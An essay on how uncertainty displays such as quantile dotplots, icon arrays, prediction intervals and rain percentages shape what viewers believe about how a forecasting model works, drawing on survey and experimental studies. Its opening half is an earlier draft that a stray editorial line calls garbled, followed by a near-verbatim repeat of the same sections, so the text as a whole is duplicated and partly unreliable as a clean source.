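# How displays of a model's uncertainty shape beliefs about how the model works

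## What an uncertainty display shows and what it leaves out

A predictive model takes in data about a situation and returns a forecast, such as when a bus will arrive or which candidate will win an election. Few forecasts are certain, so many models give a probability to each possible outcome. Together, these probabilities are the model's predictive distribution. An uncertainty display is a picture, number or sentence that shows a person all or part of a predictive distribution. Often that person is an overseer, someone who must decide whether to rely on the model, question it, override it or stop it.

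An overseer sees the display but rarely the model's mechanism, the process by which the model produces its prediction and its uncertainty. Most research on such displays examines whether people read the probabilities correctly, trust the forecast, or decide well with it. Much less of it examines what people come to believe about the mechanism, or whether some formats lead them to believe in a process that the model does not use.

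Public charts have often left out uncertainty. In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) examined 612 charts that news outlets, statistical agencies and survey organisations published online in February 2019. Of the 449 whose data required some inference from the reader, 14 showed uncertainty visually. Newsrooms do have ways to show uncertainty. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists described giving a range instead of an exact percentage when reporting election polls, and some mentioned simulation-based charts, such as those showing whether a party will clear Germany's 5% threshold.

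### The main formats

If a model predicts that a bus will arrive in 10 minutes, with a normal (bell-shaped) spread and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about two in three arrivals should fall between minutes 8 and 12.

The simplest display is a percentage, such as a 16% chance that the bus comes before minute 8. It gives the probability of one event and leaves out the rest of the distribution. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For this bus, the 80% interval runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 minutes. A confidence interval can look identical, but it shows the uncertainty in an estimated quantity such as an average. If the model had learned from 100 past trips with the same spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average arrival would run only from 9.6 to 10.4 minutes. A rider who mistook that for the range of single arrivals and reached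 the stop at 9.6 minutes would miss about four buses in ten.

Other formats show the distribution as things a viewer can count. An icon array is a grid of symbols in which the coloured share shows a probability, here 16 coloured buses out of 100. In a quantile dotplot, each dot stands for the same amount of probability, so the dots stack higher where the model gives outcomes a higher probability.

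Some displays show several forecasts at once. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes the spaghetti plot, which has one line for each model's prediction, so that viewers judge the uncertainty by how close together the lines are. Animated displays show the possibilities one after another. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015), Hullman, Resnick and Adar showed people one random draw from a distribution per frame, with a new frame every 400 milliseconds. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) lists a second animated format, Plinko, named after the game board on which balls drop through pegs.

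### How a dotplot gets its dots

Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), designed the quantile dotplot for bus riders who glance at a phone. The designer picks a number of dots, n, and places dot i at the (i − 0.5)/n quantile, the value below which the model puts a probability of (i − 0.5)/n. If F is the function that gives the probability of an arrival by time x, then

x_i = F⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n).

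With 20 dots, the first is at the 2.5% quantile and each later dot is 5 percentage points higher. For the bus above, the first four dots fall at 6.1, 7.1, 7.7 and 8.1 minutes. Three of them come before minute 8, so a rider who counts dots gets 3 out of 20, or 15%, while the exact probability is 15.9%. With this spacing, a count is never off by more than half a dot, which is 2.5 percentage points with 20 dots and 0.5 with 100.

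Kay and colleagues plotted 20 fixed quantiles, which give the same picture every time. With 20 random draws, the number of dots before minute 8 would vary from one chart to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and about one chart in thirty would show none. The fixed quantiles also let riders apply their own tolerance for risk. In an example that accompanies the charting software Vega, a rider willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left and sees when to be at the stop.

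The picture is still an approximation. No dot lies beyond 13.9 minutes, although the model assigns a 2.5% probability to that range. ggdist, a software package for drawing these charts, centres each dot in its column by default, and its documentation warns that this can move a dot to the wrong side of a cutoff. The dots at 7.7 and 8.1 minutes are close enough for that to happen.

*A Mathematical Framework and Software Implementation for Uncertainty Visualisation* (2026) points out that quantiles also require values that can be put in order, as arrival times can. Trend lines whose slope and height are both uncertain have no such order, since infinitely many combinations of slope and height correspond to the same quantile. This is one reason to draw several whole lines or to animate them.

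### Why designers turned to counts

People often reason better with counts than with percentages. Kay and colleagues cite experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which laypeople were more likely to follow Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) when a word problem said "10 out of 100" instead of "10%". According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, even children can solve such problems when given counts but fail when given conditional probabilities.

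Some of the advantage comes from telling the reader which group the number describes, and has little to do with counting. A statement that the chance of developing diabetes is 10% leaves out whose chance it is. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends saying that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes, and accepts "10% of those with pre-diabetes" as equally clear.

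Some of the evidence is less favourable. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews experiments in which it made little difference whether a percentage described one event or a share of a group, though a reanalysis of one data set found fewer correct answers to problems about individuals. There is also little evidence that icon arrays are the best kind of chart. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. Dotplots also need explaining. Pilot participants in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) did not know the format and found it fuzzier than a smooth curve, while another pilot group ranked it as more concrete after an explanation.

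Counts raise another problem when they describe a forecast. Someone could in principle find the hundred people in the diabetes example, but a forecast for one bus on one morning has no hundred real cases behind it. Its dots are points on a curve, and the viewer has to imagine the outcomes they stand for. Even specialists use the language of real cases. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* describes each dot in a quantile dotplot as "a group of cases", and Hullman and Christiansen, in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*, write of "distinct cases". Those words suit dotplots of collected data, such as the quantile dotplots of observations in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025), but they are misleading for a forecast. A viewer can't tell from the dots alone which kind of chart it is.

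### Four ways to get 70 out of 100

Suppose a factory engineer sees an icon array with 70 of its 100 figures coloured to show a 70% chance that a motor will fail this week. At least four quite different mechanisms could have produced that estimate.

The number could come from a regression formula that multiplies the motor's temperature, vibration and age by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Any change in a reading changes the number, whether the motor has deteriorated or the sensor has come loose. The formula fails when a reading is wrong, and it becomes unreliable when readings fall outside the range of the data used to set the weights, because it applies the same calculation to them anyway.

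Or the model could search an archive for the 100 past motors most like this one and find that 70 failed within a week. This number changes when new motors enter the archive or when somebody redefines "most like". The method fails if this motor differs in a way the search ignores, such as using a new lubricant. It also fails differently from the formula in extreme conditions. If this motor is running hotter than any in the archive, those 100 motors all ran cooler, so the count stays roughly the same as the temperature climbs, while the formula's number keeps rising.

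A third possibility is an ensemble, a set of models whose differing predictions are combined. If 70 of 100 models predict a failure, the engineer sees a 70% vote, which can change when models are added, dropped or retrained. That doesn't necessarily mean that motors fail 70% of the time; somebody has to check the vote against actual failures. The vote is least informative when the models share a fault. If all 100 use data from the same loose sensor, they can all be wrong at once, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

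The array could also show 100 samples of one model, such as a simulation of wear with some randomness in it. A second batch of 100 might easily give 66 or 74, since the standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points. Running 10,000 samples would cut that to under half a percentage point, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken assumption in the simulation, because every run would share it.

The icon array looks the same in all four cases. Drawing software also accepts input from different sources. For example, ggdist can make dots from collected data, repeated resampling of a data set, the output of a Bayesian model or a mathematical distribution. A display also shows only the uncertainty that someone has quantified. *MetaExplorer* (2023) makes this point about standard formats, which need a distribution or a boundary to draw. If nobody has estimated the chance that the wear simulation is wrong,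 the 100 figures don't show that chance.

### What viewers fill in

Hullman argues that viewers of a chart imagine their own process that could have generated the data. The argument builds on the statistician Andrew Gelman's proposal that examining a chart resembles checking a statistical model. Viewers imagine what else their process might have produced, and if the chart differs enough from those imagined results, they conclude that it shows something real.

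One of Hullman's examples is a chart of how consistent Democrats' and Republicans' political attitudes were, on average, in 2004 and 2014. The chart doesn't show the spread around those averages. A viewer who imagines little variation will see a real shift between the two years, while one who imagines a lot may attribute the same difference to chance. Viewers can also differ over which year to treat as the baseline. Showing the uncertainty narrows the possible interpretations because viewers have less to fill in, but Hullman warns that they may still miss which comparison the author intended.

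Hullman did not test this theoretical argument on viewers, and it does not require them to go through the steps consciously. It concerns the process that generated the data, which is not quite the same as how a forecasting model works. Extending it to forecasting models seems reasonable to me only if viewers wonder about methods at all. One chart author in Hullman's survey thought they do, and described uncertainty as the answer to an inevitable question, "how did you get these numbers?"

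The draft above breaks off in a garbled sentence. This complete version replaces it.

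## What an uncertainty display shows and what it leaves out

A predictive model takes in data and returns a forecast, such as when a bus will arrive or which candidate will win an election. Few forecasts are certain, so many models give a probability to each possible outcome. Those probabilities are the model's predictive distribution. An uncertainty display is a picture, number or sentence that shows a person all or part of a predictive distribution. Often that person is an overseer, someone who must decide whether to rely on the model, question it, override it or stop it.

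An overseer sees the display but rarely the mechanism, which is the process the model uses to produce its prediction and its uncertainty. Most research on such displays covers whether people read the probabilities correctly, trust the forecast, or decide well with it. Much less of it covers what people come to believe about the mechanism, and whether some formats lead them to believe in a process the model does not use.

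Public charts have often left out uncertainty. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts that news outlets, statistical agencies and survey organisations published online in February 2019. Of the 449 whose data called for some inference from the reader, 14 showed uncertainty visually. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists described conveying uncertainty in election polls by giving a range instead of an exact percentage, and some mentioned simulation-based charts, for instance of whether a party will clear Germany's 5% threshold.

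### The main formats

A model might predict that a bus will arrive in 10 minutes, with a normal (bell-shaped) spread and a standard deviation of 2 minutes. About two in three arrivals should then fall between minute 8 and minute 12.

The simplest display is a single percentage, such as a 16% chance that the bus will come before minute 8, which leaves out the rest of the distribution. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For this bus, the 80% interval runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 minutes. A confidence interval can look identical, but it shows uncertainty about an estimated quantity such as an average. If the model had learned from 100 past trips with the same spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average arrival would run only from 9.6 to 10.4 minutes. A rider who mistook that for the range of single arrivals and reached the stop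 at 9.6 minutes would miss about four buses in ten.

Other formats show the distribution as things a viewer can count. An icon array is a grid of symbols in which the coloured share shows a probability, here 16 coloured buses out of 100. A quantile dotplot is a chart in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability, so the dots stack higher where the model assigns more of it.

Some displays show several forecasts at once. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes the spaghetti plot, which has one line for each model's prediction. Viewers judge the uncertainty by how close together the lines are. Other displays use animation to show the possibilities over time. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015), Hullman, Resnick and Adar showed people a new frame every 400 milliseconds, each with one random draw from a distribution. *Correcting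 Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) lists a second animated format, Plinko, named after a game board on which balls drop through pegs.

### How a dotplot gets its dots

Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), designed the quantile dotplot for bus riders who glance at a phone. The designer picks a number of dots, n, and places dot i at the (i − 0.5)/n quantile, the value below which the model puts a probability of (i − 0.5)/n. If F is the function that gives the probability of an arrival by time x, then

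x_i = F⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n).

With 20 dots, the first is at the 2.5% quantile and each later dot is at a quantile 5 percentage points higher. For the bus above, the first four dots fall at 6.1, 7.1, 7.7 and 8.1 minutes. Three of them come before minute 8, so a rider who counts dots gets 3 out of 20, or 15%, compared with the exact probability of 15.9%. With dots placed this way, the count is never off by more than half a dot, which is 2.5 percentage points with 20 dots and 0.5 with 100.

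Kay and colleagues plotted 20 fixed quantiles rather than 20 random draws, so the same prediction always produces the same chart. With random draws, the number of dots before minute 8 would vary from chart to chart with a standard deviation of about 1.6, and about one chart in thirty would show no early bus. The fixed quantiles also let riders apply their own tolerance for risk. In an example that accompanies the charting software Vega, a rider willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left to find when to be at the stop.

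The picture is still an approximation. No dot lies beyond 13.9 minutes, although the model assigns a 2.5% probability to longer times. ggdist, a software package for drawing these charts, centres dots in their columns by default, and its documentation warns that this can move a dot to the wrong side of a cutoff. The dots at 7.7 and 8.1 minutes are close enough for that to happen.

Quantiles also need an order, as *A Mathematical Framework and Software Implementation for Uncertainty Visualisation* (2026) points out. Arrival times have an order, but a trend line whose slope and height are both uncertain does not, because infinitely many combinations of the two correspond to the same quantile. This is one reason to draw several whole lines or to animate them.

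### Why designers turned to counts

People often reason better with counts than with percentages. Kay and colleagues cite experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which laypeople were more likely to follow Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) when a word problem used "10 out of 100" instead of "10%". According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, even children can solve such problems with counts, but not with conditional probabilities.

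Some of the advantage of frequencies comes from naming the group they describe, which has little to do with counting. A statement that the chance of developing diabetes is 10% doesn't specify whose chance it is. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends saying that every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes, but it also allows a percentage if the sentence names the group.

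Some of the evidence is less favourable. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews experiments in which it made little difference whether a percentage described one event or a share of a group, though a reanalysis of one data set found fewer correct answers to problems about individuals. It is also unclear whether icon arrays work better than other charts. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. Dotplots also need some explanation. Pilot participants in *From Delays to Densities* (2024) did not know the format and found it fuzzier than a smooth curve, but participants in a second pilot, which explained the format, ranked it as more concrete.

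Counts are also harder to interpret when they describe a forecast. In the diabetes example, the hundred are people whom somebody could in principle find, but a forecast for one bus on one morning has no such hundred. Its dots are points on a curve, and the viewer has to imagine the outcomes they stand for. Even specialists sometimes describe these dots as if they were real cases. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* describes each dot in a quantile dotplot as "a group of cases", and Hullman and Christiansen, in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*, write of "distinct cases". Those words suit dotplots of collected data, such as the dotplots of observations in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025). A viewer cannot tell from the dots alone whether a chart shows collected data or a forecast.

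### Four ways to get 70 out of 100

Suppose a factory engineer sees an icon array with 70 of its 100 figures coloured to show a 70% chance that a motor will fail this week. At least four quite different mechanisms could have produced that estimate.

The displayed probability could come from a regression formula. The model multiplies the motor's temperature, vibration and age by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Any change in a reading changes the probability, whether the motor has deteriorated or the sensor has come loose. The formula fails when a reading is wrong. It also becomes unreliable outside the range of the data used to set the weights, where the relationship between the readings and the probability may no longer hold.

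Or the model could search an archive for the 100 past motors most like this one and find that 70 failed within a week. The count changes when new motors enter the archive or when somebody redefines "most like". The estimate is unreliable if this motor differs in a way the search ignores, such as a new lubricant. If the motor is running hotter than any in the archive, the nearest 100 cases are all cooler, so the count stays roughly the same as the temperature climbs, while a formula's number would keep rising.

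With an ensemble, a set of models or model runs whose differing predictions people use together, the engineer may be looking at a vote, such as 70 of 100 models predicting a failure. Adding, dropping or retraining models can change the vote. Motors with a 70% vote may not fail 70% of the time, so people need to check the vote against actual failures. The vote is least informative when the models share a fault. If all 100 use data from the same loose sensor, they can all be wrong together, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are right.

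The array could also show 100 samples from one model, such as a simulation of wear that includes some randomness. A second batch of 100 might easily give 66 or 74, since the standard deviation is about 4.6 percentage points. Running 10,000 samples would reduce the standard deviation to under half a percentage point, but it would not correct a mistaken assumption in the simulation, because every run uses that assumption.

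The icon array looks the same in all four cases. Dotplots are ambiguous in the same way, because ggdist can make them from collected data, repeated resampling of a data set, the output of a Bayesian model or a mathematical distribution. A display also shows only the uncertainty that somebody has quantified. *MetaExplorer* (2023) makes this point about standard formats, which need a distribution or a boundary to draw. If nobody has estimated the chance that the wear simulation is wrong, the 100 figures don't reflect that chance.

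### What viewers fill in

Hullman argues that viewers of a chart imagine for themselves a process that could have generated the data. They then imagine what else that process might have produced, and if the chart differs enough from those imagined results, they conclude that it shows something real. This argument builds on the statistician Andrew Gelman's proposal that examining a chart resembles checking a statistical model.

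One of Hullman's examples is a chart of how consistent the political attitudes of Democrats and Republicans were, on average, in 2004 and 2014. The chart doesn't show the spread around those averages. A viewer who imagines little variation will see a real shift between the two years, while one who imagines a lot may attribute the same gap to chance. Showing the uncertainty leaves less for the viewer to guess, but Hullman warns that viewers may still miss which comparison the author had in mind.

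Hullman did not test this theoretical argument on viewers. It also concerns the process that generated the data, which is not quite the same as how a forecasting model works. Still, if people imagine an unseen process behind a chart of averages, they probably imagine one behind a forecast too. One chart author in Hullman's survey said that someone will inevitably ask "how did you get these numbers?" and described uncertainty as the answer.

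A mechanism misreading is the belief that a model produced its prediction by a process it does not use. The engineer makes this mistake by thinking that 70 figures calculated from a formula came from 70 motors that burnt out. A referent misreading is a mistake about what a mark in a display stands for, as when viewers of election forecasts thought that dots showing possible outcomes were votes. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe the deterministic construal error, which is reading a display of uncertainty as a display of definite quantities. A rider would make this error by thinking that the interval from 7.4 to 12.6 minutes is when the bus will be standing at the stop.

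The errors can occur together. Somebody who mistakes 100 dots for 100 polls will probably conclude that the model works by counting polls. But the engineer might know that each figure stands for one percentage point and still be wrong about where the 70 came from.

All of this differs from misjudging the size of a probability. Hullman, Resnick and Adar showed 96 people an error-bar chart of two chemicals in vials of seawater and asked how often there was more of one than of the other. The instructions had explained what the marks showed and where the measurements came from. The correct answer was 75%, but more than half of the viewers still guessed about 50 points too low.

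### When the right number is not enough

Some decisions do not depend on the model's mechanism, such as whether a formula or a simulation produced the probability. Suppose a preventive stop costs the factory C and avoids a breakdown costing L. If the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, the engineer, with no other information, should stop the motor when the probability of a breakdown exceeds C/L.

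Hullman discusses a similar case in a blog post, *Subtleties of discretized density plots*. In one project, each frame of an animation showed 50 points resampled from 50 real observations. Viewers might mistake the frames for historical data and believe their company had far more data than it did. Hullman asks how much this matters if the viewers' decisions are suitably cautious, but leaves the question unresolved.

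How the model produces the 70% can matter a good deal to an overseer, because calibration describes many cases together and an overseer has to notice the one that is different. Suppose the engineer discovers that the vibration sensor has come loose. If the model is a formula that gives vibration most of the weight, the 70% is worthless. If the model picked its 100 past motors by their vibration, it picked the wrong ones. If it is an ensemble in which only ten models use that sensor, the count can be off by at most ten. A simulation that takes no live readings is unaffected. An engineer who understands what the 70% means but wrongly thinks the model is an ensemble will keep relying on a useless forecast, and one who wrongly thinks it is a formula may discard a sound one.

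Kay and colleagues found that expert users of OneBusAway, a transit app, checked when a bus had last reported its position to decide how far to trust the predicted arrival time. The designers considered showing this in their new display but left it out because they thought a better model should account for old data when it calculates the probabilities. That is sensible if the model does so, but otherwise riders lose the cue they used to decide when to doubt a prediction. The experiment that followed tested how accurately and confidently people read probabilities from the charts, but not whether they could tell when a forecast was out of date.

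## Rain probabilities and temperature ranges

The chance of rain, given as a bare percentage, is probably the uncertainty display that people see most often. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, cite a survey in which 96% of American adults used weather forecasts and saw almost four a day on average. Even without dots or figures to misinterpret, readers have to decide what the number is a percentage of, and some also form a view of where it came from.

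### How a weather service gets to 30%

A weather model starts from observations, such as readings from satellites and ocean buoys, and calculates how the atmosphere will develop. The observations are never exact, so forecasters run the model many times with slightly different starting values, such as a little more wind. Styler's *Что на самом деле значат проценты осадков в прогнозе погоды* relays an example from Grahame Madge, a spokesperson for the UK's Met Office, in which 7 of 10 runs have rain and the app shows 70%.

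Forecasters have not agreed on a single method for calculating the chance of rain, and some weather services adjust the number more than others in light of meteorologists' experience, according to Juanchich and Sirota. Services also differ in the event they forecast. Juanchich and Sirota describe the Met Office as counting model runs with at least 1 mm of rain anywhere in the area. In the United States, the number is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at any specific point, according to Eli Jacks of the National Weather Service in NPR's *Confusion with a Chance of Clarity* (2014). Scattered showers can hit some part of a county on most summer afternoons but rarely hit a particular house.

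The American definition leads to a formula, which the Croatian newspaper Večernji list explains in *Cijelo vrijeme krivo gledate prognozu*:

probability of rain = C × A.

C is the forecaster's confidence that it will rain somewhere in the area, and A is the share of the area that would get wet if it did. A forecaster who is certain of rain over 30% of the area forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and so does one who is 50% sure of rain over 60% of it. Either way, a point picked at random has a 30% chance of getting wet. In the first case rain will cover 30% of the area, while in the second it will cover either 60% or nothing. A reader who takes "30%" to mean 30% of the area is therefore sometimes right, but can't tell from the number alone which case applies.

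If a weather service is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, whatever method the service uses. People therefore can't tell from a good record how the service produced the number.

### What people in five cities took it to mean

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002. They chose cities that differed widely in how long the public had been seeing rain probabilities.

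| City | People surveyed | Rain probabilities in the mass media |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s |
| Milan | 203 | only on the internet |
| Athens | 108 | none |

Participants imagined a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and chose the most and least appropriate of three interpretations: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists intend the third interpretation.

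About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days, a quarter chose the time and a few chose the region. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose the days. The time was the most common choice in all four, and people there named the days as the worst interpretation more often than any other. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the days, with a correlation of 0.2, or about 4% of the variation in answers.

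Like the bare diabetes percentage, the forecast leaves out the group it describes, and Gigerenzer and colleagues think people therefore supply their own. They give the example of a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

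Choosing the time or the region is a referent misreading that also treats the rain as certain and only its hours or place as uncertain. Which interpretation people chose seems to have had a small effect on what they would do. On average, those who chose the days would take an umbrella on an hour's errand when the chance of rain reached 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who chose the time and 50.6% for those who chose the region.

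Participants also explained the forecast in their own words. Most who named a group of cases mentioned time, region or days, but several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that "3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain". Gigerenzer and colleagues give no percentage for this answer, and it was not one of the three options, so the survey doesn't show how common the belief was. The answer is still striking because it describes how the number was produced. These people thought it came from a count of expert opinions, though the sentence they had heard didn't mention experts or counting.

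People who thought a rain probability reported a vote among meteorologists were wrong about any service that counts model runs, but the idea wasn't far-fetched in 2002. Greek officials told Gigerenzer and colleagues that meteorologists often met just before a broadcast to debate the forecast and reach a consensus. Two meteorologists in Hamburg wrote that a rain probability was usually the consulting meteorologist's subjective estimate. Both practices involve human judgement, though neither is a vote.

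A farmer who thinks a 90% forecast means nine out of ten experts agree will probably overestimate how much independent checking has gone into it. Like the motor models with the loose sensor, 50 runs that start from the same faulty buoy readings can all be wrong together. Ten meteorologists looking at the sky and the radar would have a better chance of noticing the error.

### How much depends on the wording of the answers

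Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people avoided the right answer in such surveys because it used the odd phrase "days like tomorrow". They asked 92 Americans to rate five interpretations of a 30% chance of rain. Participants rated the one about days as the hardest to understand and imagine, the least useful and the least correct. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible.

In a second study, 114 Americans were offered a different correct answer, that it will rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of these, 59% chose it, 20% chose the answer about the region, 10% chose the one about time, and the rest wrote their own. Among those who chose a listed answer, 67% were right, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used the phrase about days. On another question, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all.

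An older survey supports this. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Murphy and others of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 3% chose the answer that the percentage referred to time, and 3% chose area. The other two options were longer sentences, one about rain at a particular point and the other about rain somewhere in the area. Most people chose the second, which was also wrong. Because the results depend so much on the answers offered, it makes little sense to quote a single figure for how many people misunderstand rain forecasts.

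The new answer in Juanchich and Sirota's study also describes how forecasters get the number. The 67% who chose it may not all know about the model runs, because the survey didn't offer "30% of meteorologists" as an alternative. Some may have had a panel of meteorologists in mind, since an "ensemble of forecasts" can sound like the opinions of a group of people. In a pilot study, 121 people had read several interpretations and picked what someone had most likely used to compute the probability in each: minutes, square metres, forecasters, simulations or days like tomorrow. For the sentence about the ensemble, 60% picked simulations, but 29% picked forecasters.

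The answer traditionally counted as right has a similar problem. For the sentence about days like tomorrow, 69% of the pilot participants picked days and 18% picked simulations. Someone who takes that sentence as an account of how the service works thinks it searches an archive, like the search that found 70 failed motors among 100. That person might distrust the forecast in unprecedented weather, although a model that calculates the movement of air doesn't need a matching day on record. So people can choose the right answer in Gigerenzer and colleagues' survey and still be wrong about the mechanism. The pilot comes closest to testing this, but its participants were asked what each sentence implied, not how weather services work.

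### Saying that it might stay dry

The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments in which Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols looked for a forecast that people would misread less often. The participants were more than 450 college students from the Pacific Northwest.

In the first experiment, each student saw a low or high chance of rain with a cloud, pie chart or bar graph icon. The students then answered questions about how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", which 43% of students gave both times. The others were more likely to say they would take an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, which fits the slightly lower umbrella thresholds in the five-city survey. The second experiment used open questions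 and found about the same level of understanding. Most students only restated the probability. Juanchich and Sirota counted 23 of 169 answers that addressed which event was uncertain.

The third experiment compared the usual chance-of-rain forecast with two alternatives. One added the chance of no rain, as in "30% chance of rain and 70% chance of no rain", and the other added a pie chart. Across all three versions, 52% of students knew that they couldn't tell the time or the area of the rain from the forecast. Students had significantly lower odds of making a mistake when the chance of no rain was written out. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, Begley also credits the pie chart, but in the university's account, only the wording helped.

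The extra words probably help because they mention the possibility of a day without rain, which the misreading leaves out. But a reader can still suppose that it will be dry for 70% of the day. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended adding a more explicit explanation, that there will be at least a trace of rain 3 out of 10 times that meteorologists make this prediction. They did not test it, and Juanchich and Sirota report that earlier attempts to clarify which cases the percentage refers to had brought slight improvements at best.

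Explanations for the public are not always reliable either. BGR's *What The Percent Chance On A Weather Forecast Really Means* (February 2026) quotes the National Weather Service's definition, which applies to a single point, but also explains a 45% chance of sunny skies in New York City as a 45% chance that the whole city will be sunny.

### A temperature range read as a high and a low

Rain either happens or doesn't, but a temperature forecast can show a prediction interval. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) tested several ways of showing one. The forecasts gave a best estimate and an 80% interval for both the daytime high and the nighttime low. For example, the best estimate of the daytime high might be 41°F, with an 80% chance of a high between 38°F and 44°F. One display drew the interval as a bracket with the best estimate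 in the middle and both ends labelled. A prominent key defined each number.

Despite the key, 36% of participants thought that the top of the bracket was the day's high and the bottom was the night's low. Savelli and Joslyn were not looking for this mistake, but found it when they asked participants for the most likely temperatures. The answer for the day should have been about 41°F, but some people gave the top of the bracket, and for the night they gave the bottom of the other bracket. They had mistaken the uncertainty in the forecast for the ordinary difference between day and night temperatures, which weather websites often show.

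*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes Joslyn and Savelli's attempts to fix the display. They replaced the solid bracket with broken lines, and then with a bar whose ends were blurred and transparent, both of which visualisation experts had recommended for showing uncertainty. They also turned the bracket round so that people would read the best estimate first, and moved the key inside the forecast. People made the mistake about as often each time. They still misread the bracket when Joslyn and Savelli added a line between the day's high and the night's low to show the daily swing separately. Some even misread a version with only the best estimate and a plus-or-minus figure, although they had to add or subtract to get the wrong temperature.

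When the researchers then removed the picture and put the interval in words, 94% of participants correctly identified the day's high and the night's low.

Mistaking the bottom of an interval for the forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the best estimate of the night's low is 34°F, with an 80% interval from 30°F to 38°F. If the spread is normal, the chance of a temperature below freezing (32°F) is about 26%. Someone who makes this mistake expects 30°F and a certain frost, although the chance of a night that cold is 10%. If protecting a crop costs 40% of what a frost would destroy, the grower should leave it uncovered, but this reader will pay to cover it.

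Joslyn and Savelli report that the misreading harmed people's decisions about freeze and heat warnings, but that decisions were no worse overall with the bracket than with text. Both can be true if the harm fell on a minority and was too small to show in the average. People shown either kind of interval made better decisions than people shown only a single temperature. People who gave the ends of the brackets presumably thought the model had returned definite temperatures, but the experiments tested only understanding and decisions, so they don't show how people imagined the model had calculated those temperatures.

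*Corrigendum* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2022) corrects the figure in the review that shows these displays. The text version was printed with an impossible range, at or above 44°F and at or below 38°F, instead of an 80% chance of a high between 38°F and 44°F. The night's bar in that version was also yellow instead of blue, and the version with the key inside had a sentence about "8 out of 10 days" instead of a percentage. The correction concerns the figure in the review, and the original 2013 paper had already reported almost no misreadings with text. The error in the text version would matter a great deal if participants had seen it, because text was the only format that worked. Joslyn and Savelli say their conclusions stand.

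### Why people turn a range into definite temperatures

Joslyn and Savelli's explanation is that people settle on a definite reading, without noticing that there is another, because one outcome is easier to think about than several with different probabilities. Most forecasts they have seen gave single values, which encourages this reading. When a picture looks familiar, they may also think they already understand it and don't need the key.

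Inattention doesn't seem to explain these errors, because putting the key inside the forecast didn't reduce them. In a follow-up with Nemec, also in 2013, errors didn't fall even when the experimenter read the key aloud to every participant. People who calculated a wrong temperature from a plus-or-minus figure weren't being careless either.

That last result is also a slight problem for Joslyn and Savelli. If people choose the definite reading to save effort, they could have copied the temperature on the screen. A small sum may be easier than keeping several possible outcomes in mind, but the temperature experiments, as Joslyn and Savelli describe them, did not vary how much people had to think about. The nearest evidence comes from *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, in which Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) tested a broader group than college students. Working memory and numeracy only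 partly explained the errors, and removing the picture again eliminated the definite reading.

Familiarity with weather charts explains this mistake better than a general preference for certainty does. That preference would lead people to pick a definite temperature, such as the best estimate, but many picked a high and a low, as on a weather website. People who read the text version knew those websites too, yet nearly all of them got it right, so the habit of seeing a high and a low must depend at least partly on how the forecast looks.

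The text and picture versions differ in more than the presence of a picture, though. In the sentence "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F", both temperatures are explicitly tied to the daytime high. With the bracket, readers have to look up what the marks mean in the key. Text may have worked partly because readers didn't have to make that connection themselves. The errors with the plus-or-minus version, which had no bracket, also suggest that the drawing was not the only cause.

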